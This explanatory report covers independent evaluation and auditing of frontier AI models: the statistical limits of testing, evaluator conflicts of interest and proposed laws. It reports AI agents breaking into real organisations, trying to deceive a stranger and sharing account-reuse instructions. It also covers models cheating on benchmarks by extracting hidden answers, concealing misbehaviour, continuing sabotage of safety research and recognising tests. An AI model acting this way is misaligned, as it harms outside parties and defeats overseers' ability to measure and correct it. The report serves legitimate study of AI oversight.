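The percentages are poor estimates of what even another test of the same kind would find, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Nine runs with unsanctioned actions are therefore weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be.

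### Why a clean result proves less

One run was enough to show that Mythos 5 would sometimes try to deceive a stranger to complete a task, although the attempt failed. Similarly, one solved task usually shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the test was poor. Even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone in July, the model might still have been willing to. The tasks might have given it no reason to, the evaluators might have stopped it too early, or its attempts might be too rare to appear in 122 runs.

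Statistics can put a limit only on the last of these explanations. Suppose all 122 runs had been clean, and that each run independently had the same chance *p* of an unsanctioned action. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level of confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model takes no unsanctioned action in n test runs, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of such actions at about 3 ÷ n. For 122 clean runs, that limit is about 2.5%. At that rate, a million runs would include some 24,600 with an unsanctioned action. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million clean runs.

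The five models with no incidents had only 44 runs between them. If AISI divided these about evenly, each model had roughly nine, and a model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would have a 7.5% chance of no incidents in nine. The July results therefore don't show that those five models are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The calculation also assumes that later use resembles the test, and Anthropic has learned how much that assumption matters. It found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests. The break-ins involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, so a sample of 122 transcripts would have had about a 0.5% chance of including any of them.

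Anthropic then built a simulated version of the task from the worst incident, with no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, though such behaviour was very rare across Anthropic's cyber tests as a whole. For two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the rate was roughly 30%.

The company admitted that its testing before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It had never run a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Millions more runs of its old tests might not have revealed the problem. The company has since added a task of this kind, but it expects other gaps remain and calls representative alignment testing an open research problem.

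### How one scoring choice changes a conclusion

An apparent success can also mislead if the model cheated. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates a model's "time horizon" from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

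When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
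| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

By the usual method, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released several months earlier, and behind Mythos. Counting the model's cheating as success in the same transcripts raises the estimate to nearly seven 40-hour working weeks, which would be an alarming jump.

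None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success overstates the ability if the model could only cheat. Leaving it out avoids both errors but removes the data for several long tasks, which affect a strong model's estimate the most. The missing data is why the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

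METR did not consider any of the figures from the time-horizon test robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and partly on the long-term trend, when it judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. The time-horizon test alone could not have supported that conclusion.

The Decoder reported that AISI found every model it examined tried to cheat on its cyber tasks, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking the models about their cheating does not solve the problem, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes. It believes that no successful cheating has inflated those results, but the automated monitor it also uses may miss some attempts.

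### Short testing windows

Outside evaluators get little time with a model before its release. METR, for example, received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025. An evaluator can run hundreds of tasks at once, but people still have to read the transcripts to work out what the agents did, and that takes time. If they find a problem near the end, the developer has little time to fix it and the evaluator has even less to test the fix.

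Some behaviour takes longer to appear than a short review allows. The runs in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The longest would not have finished within Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

METR would prefer that developers run such tests earlier, before or during training. That gives evaluators more time, but they then have to check that later training did not change the result. Better tools can also save some time. In 2026 AISI released optstop, which keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise, and Transect, which helps people decide which parts of an agent's work to read closely.

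### Weak elicitation

An evaluator can underestimate a model by stopping it too soon. Most tests limit how many tokens an agent may use, and therefore how long it can work on a problem. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a low score at a single tight limit may reflect the test rather than the model. The Decoder reports that when AISI tried different limits on seven benchmarks in the same research, success rates rose by up to 25% with more computing power. Newer models gained the most, so a fixed limit can also make progress look slower than it is.

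AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that evaluators should take the compute limit into account, which they can do by reporting scores at several limits instead of reducing a model's ability to one number. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, it is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability. A regulator who wants to know whether a model is below a dangerous level of ability then has to decide how much money an attacker would spend on running it.

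Stronger elicitation also makes testing more dangerous. In July, open internet access gave the agents tools that a real attacker would have, and some used it to reach real targets. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing around 1 October, after tightening internet controls, starting to monitor runs live and reassessing its test design. The institute now requires a reason each time it grants internet access. Tighter controls could lower some scores if they keep agents from tools that a criminal could freely download.

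### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it recognizes that it is being tested, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. This problem mainly affects alignment tests, but a model could also hide its capabilities.

In April 2026, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported on four of Anthropic's Claude models, including pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. AISI placed them in 297 scenarios as research agents inside an AI company. None sabotaged the research without prompting. By the rule of three, each model could still do so in up to about 1% of similar scenarios, assuming it ran once in each scenario and the runs were independent.

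When asked, all four models could also reliably tell the scenarios apart from records of real use. AISI could not rule out that the models noticed the difference without being asked, or that it changed what they did, but this result does not show either.

To partly make up for the lack of sabotage to study, AISI gave the models a work history in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. The more realistic test had missed this difference between models. A model would rarely face this situation in real work, though it might if it took over a task from another model.

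Researchers are still working out how to measure evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models recognise a particular benchmark, which could help evaluators replace the most recognisable ones. The paper also found that its measurements were sensitive to which model produced the examples of ordinary use. That choice accounted for about 11% of the variation in results and could change which models ranked as most aware.

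A model can also mistake the real world for a test. During its attack, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation, but later said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account. When its researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. AISI's analysis of its own July runs was similarly mixed on whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people.

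This makes the newer models' results hard to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in Anthropic's simulated task only after correctly stating that it was simulated. If the targets were real, they might stop, or they might convince themselves, as Mythos 5 did, that the targets were simulated. Testing this directly would mean letting them attack real targets, so evaluators have to combine simulations with close monitoring of real use.

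### Tasks that are too easy

A test stops distinguishing between models once they solve nearly all of its tasks. By May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in one of AISI's cyber test suites, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Without the limit, AISI could not have calculated a reliable time horizon. Such a result shows that a model can solve the hardest tasks in the test, but not how much more it can do.

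The obvious remedy is harder tasks, such as the larger simulated networks that AISI uses. These cost more to build and are harder to check for flaws. A flaw can make a task impossible, which AISI thinks pushes models towards rule-breaking, so it now does more to check that each task can be solved in the intended way. But a developer who wants to know how a model behaves when it is stuck also needs some deliberately impossible tasks, run in an environment the model cannot leave.

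### Models in use before anyone outside tests them

Pre-release tests come too late to prevent harm that occurs inside the company before release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists misuse by insiders, theft of a model and harmful actions by autonomous systems among the risks before public deployment. Tests tied to release can also miss models that the company never plans to release. OpenAI did not intend to release the research prototype that was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, so a rule requiring outside tests before release would not have applied to it.

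Even a review before internal use can miss a lot. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged only after Anthropic's 24-hour review, during monitored use by staff. The institute still wants tests before deployment, but would rely more on releasing a model in stages, monitoring it live and requiring periodic reapproval.

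Outside evaluators can help earlier if developers let them. For example, AISI tested models in sabotage scenarios designed to imitate internal deployment, and Anthropic supplied two of the models before releasing them. An evaluator could run the same scenarios before a developer's employees get a model, but the developer would then have to delay its own use until the results arrived.

### Questions that need an audit

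GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR found this partly reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents, which suggested that it would also detect worse ones. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release test cannot settle whether it had, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

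Several other safety questions also depend on evidence that the model cannot supply.

| Question | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|
| Did training reward a model for hiding misbehaviour? | Training records and the results of earlier monitoring |
| Has a model acted outside its authorised scope during internal use? | Transcripts and incident logs |
| Did staff test a model before their colleagues began using it? | Dated test results and approvals |
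| Could an insider or a thief copy the weights? | Security systems and access records |
| Did a bad test result change any decision? | Internal documents and interviews with those who decided |

Anthropic's search for break-ins shows how much such records can add. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company came across a set that its first search had missed, and found in it a fourth incident, from January 2026. This incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so an evaluator who tested only the released model could not have discovered it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to a wider range of transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

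## How independent the evaluators are

An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, what other business it does with the developer, who can end its access, and where its staff come from and go next. Anthropic, for example, chose METR to investigate its four incidents and could have chosen someone else. Some evaluators take no money from a developer but would have nothing to study if the developer ended their access.

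### Who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this was a concern. A developer can benefit from this choice even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three honest groups use different methods and would find a certain fault with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. Picking a group at random gives a 50% chance of finding the fault, but the developer can lower that to 30% by picking the first group.

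Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team. The company has a good reason to vet people who will see its secrets, but the same power would let it keep out a particular critic.

Developers also decide whether an outside assessment happens. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to complement their own work. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found 519 evaluations in 75 published system cards and classed 68% of them as internal. That leaves about 166 from outside, and the same few evaluators appear repeatedly. The study could count only what developers and evaluators disclosed.

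The idea that AI companies should not choose their own evaluators is at least two years old. According to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), the letter's signatories wanted independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications to study a company's models, partly for this reason.

### Fees, free access and other business

Anthropic pays Accenture for Faculty's evaluation work. The two companies also have a joint business group, announced in December 2025, that promotes Anthropic's tools to large firms. When NPR asked about this for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention the potential conflict, and Anthropic did not respond.

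Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it hardly needs the evaluation fees. Its sales partnership with Anthropic is the bigger worry, because a harsh report on Claude could make Claude harder for Accenture's consultants to sell. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists Anthropic's criteria for independence, which include owning no Anthropic shares and not depending on the company financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough to meet the criterion on financial dependence, but it still has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success.

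METR takes no payment from Anthropic or OpenAI, but it has disclosed that its free use of companies' models and its work with nonpublic ones give it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with those companies. If it had to pay for the tokens it uses, it would have to ask donors for more money or analyse fewer transcripts.

Evaluators that rely on donations have a different weakness. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that much of the money for evaluations comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, so several evaluators could shrink at once if one funder changed its mind. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the current arrangement brittle and warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

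According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI, which Goodfire assesses, considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. The refusal is good evidence that Goodfire wants to stay separate. But Goodfire may still hope for another offer, and critical findings about OpenAI could make one less likely. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, which could make OpenAI more cautious about what it shows Goodfire's staff.

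### Who can end the access

For a nonprofit evaluator, losing access can be worse than losing a fee, because other funding can replace the fee but not access to an unreleased model. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that privileged access "comes at a cost". Developers have discussed banning embedded evaluators from working at two companies at once. If they adopt it, a team that falls out with its developer will have no other company to work with.

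Researchers who test public models can also lose access if a company suspends their accounts for breaking its terms of service. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that companies promise not to penalise good-faith research, even when the research exposes them to criticism.

Government institutes do not depend on developers' fees. The UK's AISI argues in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that outside evaluations are often more legitimate because the evaluators have no conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to examine. But AISI has no power to require access to American models, and in 2026 it nearly lost its early access to them. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models from AISI until American authorities had judged them secure. NDTV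 Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the administration reversed the order in October after British lobbying. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

An institute in this position has a reason to stay on good terms with two governments as well as with the developers. The American institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were not legally binding either, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

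### Former colleagues and shared beliefs

METR has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with such staff. It says it has since adopted a conflict of interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias.

The field is so small that some overlap between evaluators and developers is inevitable. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. Former employees know where a company keeps its records and which questions staff find awkward, but some still own shares in it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company.

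Critics have drawn opposite conclusions from METR's connections. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, relies on a New York Post report that METR grew out of a research group led by Paul Christiano, Amodei's former housemate and OpenAI colleague. It also objects to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, by someone who shares that worry, argues that evaluators such as METR, Apollo and AISI have ended up helping the companies.

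Friendship could make METR too gentle with Anthropic. A shared fear of AI could instead make it too ready to find danger or too sympathetic to Anthropic's policy proposals. METR reported that Anthropic had publicly understated its acceleration, which is evidence against simple favouritism. A belief in fast AI progress might also have inclined METR toward that conclusion, but this is less likely because its team had expected a smaller acceleration.

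### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. A few weeks earlier, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' misbehaviour.

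OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The researchers published their own account on 8 October. OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported. OpenAI did not say what information they had mishandled.

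Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In their letter, the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

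Neither side has published the messages or the policies that would settle the matter. Both accounts concern information that went to an outside group, so they overlap more than they first appear to. An employee explaining an incident to an auditor constantly has to decide what the auditor needs to see, and could break a company rule in good faith. A company that wanted to remove a critic could use the same rule as a pretext.

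The evidence is mixed. OpenAI had tolerated blunt public criticism. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so. But a company can tolerate critical posts on social media and still object to staff who help outsiders examine its systems. Wang said the three were not the first to leave in suspicious circumstances. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly dismissed two other safety researchers for alleged leaking (Transformer, *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*).

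Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Instead, OpenAI named METR as an assessor in November, though for a narrower study than METR had proposed. The effect on other employees is less clear. In a post quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This account is second-hand, but even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three employees, an engineer who doesn't know which rule the three broke has a reason to tell an assessor as little as possible. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague.

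### The evaluators' letter and the first standards

In September 2026, evaluators published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for their work. By mid-October, more than 200 researchers had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to AI companies and be safe from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide, they also think an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses.

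Faculty would fail that last condition because of Accenture's partnership with Anthropic. Goodfire might fail it too, since OpenAI's researchers use its tools. The condition would also favour nonprofits over the consultancies that compete with them for this work, though that doesn't make it a bad condition.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum operating conditions and includes questions about how an evaluation was done and what conflicts of interest the evaluator has. In its answers about GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the model before release, but it got only four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio went ahead with a narrower evaluation.

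Readers of that disclosure can judge how much weight to give the result, but the standard did not give SecureBio more time. An evaluator that refuses such terms may get no access. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, works for Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, so the people drafting the rules also have to bargain with the companies.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is working on standards for auditing whole companies. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding framework has 47 co-authors and defines four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a short audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Such a common scale would make it harder for a developer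 to use the same word for a four-day test and a four-month investigation.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from audits of industrial pollution in India. The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010 and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

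They worked with 473 plants and randomly put about half in a treatment group. The other plants kept choosing and paying their auditors as before. For the treatment plants, the researchers made these changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
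- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. For particulates, a common air pollutant, they reported only 7% of plants above the limit, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors.

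Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants in the treatment group, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the central pool or the repeat measurements. This matters for AI because a developer might accept one change and refuse the rest.

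### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The Enron case is a warning about auditors doing other business with their clients. The American energy company collapsed in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's building, and some of Enron's senior finance staff had come from Andersen. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to Enron's treatment of certain deals, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from the work.

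Nobody can tell how much the consulting fees contributed, since Andersen would have wanted to keep the audit fee anyway. Congress addressed several of these ties in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law bars auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and requires the lead partner to be replaced after five years. If one of a firm's auditors leaves to become a client's finance chief, the firm must wait a year before auditing that client again. Board members from outside management hire the auditor, and a new oversight board, funded by a levy, inspects the auditors' work.

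Listed companies in the United States still choose and pay their own auditors, which the Gujarat reforms did not allow. But a board inspects the auditors' work, much as technicians in Gujarat checked auditors by repeating their measurements.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them by lottery. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, estimates that the world has a few dozen AI evaluation organisations, and only a handful can assess any one risk, such as help with biological weapons. Many of the other experts work for the developers, as an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) points out.

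A shortage of evaluators makes strict conflict rules hard to apply. Suppose five groups can do a certain assessment, and each has a 50% chance of a disqualifying tie to the developer in question. The chance that at most one group is eligible, making random selection impossible, is then 19%. With 20 groups, it is about 0.002%. Punishing a bad evaluator can also worsen the shortage. Andersen's collapse reduced the world's five largest accounting firms to four, and AI has far fewer specialists than accounting.

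Repeat checks would deter AI evaluators less than they deter pollution auditors. A pollution auditor visits many plants each year and can expect someone to check one of their readings soon. An AI evaluator might write two major reports a year, so if a second team repeated one report in five, the first check would come after two and a half years on average.

Technicians in Gujarat could also show that a number was wrong. A second AI team could rerun a test on the same saved model, which is easier than remeasuring a chimney because the smoke changes every day. But METR's hardest judgement at Anthropic was about what had caused the acceleration, and another team could disagree in good faith.

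AI evaluators are more likely to choose safer questions, accept less time or soften their wording so that a developer will invite them back than to invent results. Many of Gujarat's auditors did invent results, but there is no sign that AI evaluators do. Paying evaluators from a central pool would do little to prevent the likelier problem as long as the developer still decides whom to invite.

### Remedies and what they cost

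| Remedy | What it would prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body assigns evaluators | Developers picking lenient ones | Some evaluators would lack the right expertise |
| A levy on developers pays for evaluations | Dependence on a client's fees | Someone needs the power to collect and spend the money |
| No other business with the developer | Conflicts like Accenture's | It excludes firms that could supply many staff quickly |
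| A wait before staff change sides | Evaluators going easy on a future employer | Fewer people would take the job |
| A second team repeats some of the work | Careless or friendly reports | It uses scarce experts and exposes secrets to more people |
| Access for a fixed term | Threats to end access early | A developer could be stuck with a poor evaluator |
| Job protection for staff who talk to evaluators | Silence out of fear | Real leaks become harder to punish |
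| Disclosure of every tie | Readers trusting a report too much | Little, but the ties remain |

Money is the easier problem, because ten evaluators at each of five developers would cost $25 million a year at an invented figure of $500,000 per person. That is about 0.04% of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic alone was on course for in August. Developers can pay researchers far more than a nonprofit can, so a levy might do the most good by raising evaluators' salaries to persuade them to stay.

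The shortage of evaluators will take longer to fix. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups could also act as evaluators. They have fewer commercial ties, but many would need training and security clearance before a developer would give them access to an unreleased model.

Until then, a developer could vet several evaluators in advance and let an outside body draw one for each assessment. The developer would still control the list, but it could no longer choose the most lenient evaluator whenever a model looked troublesome. Vetting extra evaluators would take the developer some time, and more outsiders would learn its secrets as different evaluators were drawn.

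## Making outside evaluation compulsory

No law required Anthropic to give METR employee-like access, so Anthropic could withdraw it. A statute can bind rivals that never promised such access, give evaluators a right of access that the developer cannot revoke, and let someone stop a release when an evaluation goes badly. Most rules that governments have adopted do only the first.

### Rules in Europe and the American states

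The table gives SB 813 and AB 1405, two California measures about auditors, in their 2025 versions.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Right of entry | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Companies offering the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | The European Commission can demand access; the code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
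| California SB 53 | Developers training above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties falling on those earning over $500 million a year | None | None |
| California SB 813 | Developers that volunteer for certification | Set by the certifying body | None, though a developer can lose its certificate |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An independent audit every year from 2028 | The audit itself does not stop one |
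| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers as SB 53 | None | None |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to meeting all three tests. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Companies have had to evaluate new models of this kind since 2 August 2025. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break the rules or refuse access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $65 billion could be fined nearly $2 billion. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it cannot stop a developer in San Francisco from using the model in its own research.

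The duty to hire outside evaluators comes from the code of practice, not the Act itself. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside test if the new model is at least as safe, for that risk, as another model whose risk is already acceptable. It can also skip the test if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

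The first exception makes sense for a minor update, but the developer makes the comparison before any outsider has tested the new model. Meta declined to sign the code, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a large developer's report on a new model to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, so a developer that used none can comply by reporting that. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $65 billion. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It raises the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California allows 15 days. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created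 an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left out this ban.

AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct, but it would not require any developer to have an audit. SB 813 would make certification voluntary and give developers certified by an approved private body some protection against lawsuits over injuries. This could attract companies that fear being sued, but it would also weaken victims' claims if the certifier had missed something.

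### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Newsday reported that in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets officials vet advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. The president of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the order but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026)). Three months later the review framework was still confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it.

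The White House Accord of 29 September describes four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces the clause on outsiders, which commits a company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

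Under that wording, an auditor could approve a weak control that worked as the company had designed it. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the clause does not mention the public or the government. It also sets no deadline or minimum level of access. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method and leaves standards to later meetings of the companies.

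Nobody can enforce the accord, because it is not a law or a contract with penalties, and it appoints no official to judge whether companies comply. Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, so even the moral obligation does not apply to every serious rival.

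In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The signatories wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so a signatory that later opposed an audit law would have to explain what had changed.

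### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal bill on audits, the *FRONTIER Act*. It sorts developers into tiers by computing power, revenue and spending on AI. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | None, but reports on new models must say how far third parties took part |
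| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | A yearly audit of whether the developer follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The sponsors' discussion draft in June had applied the strictest scrutiny more widely. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo audits by licensed auditors every six months.

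The bill includes two kinds of outside check. The yearly auditor determines whether the company followed its framework. The licensed verifier also assesses whether the framework, the company's practices and its safeguards are good enough, and must cover models the company uses only internally.

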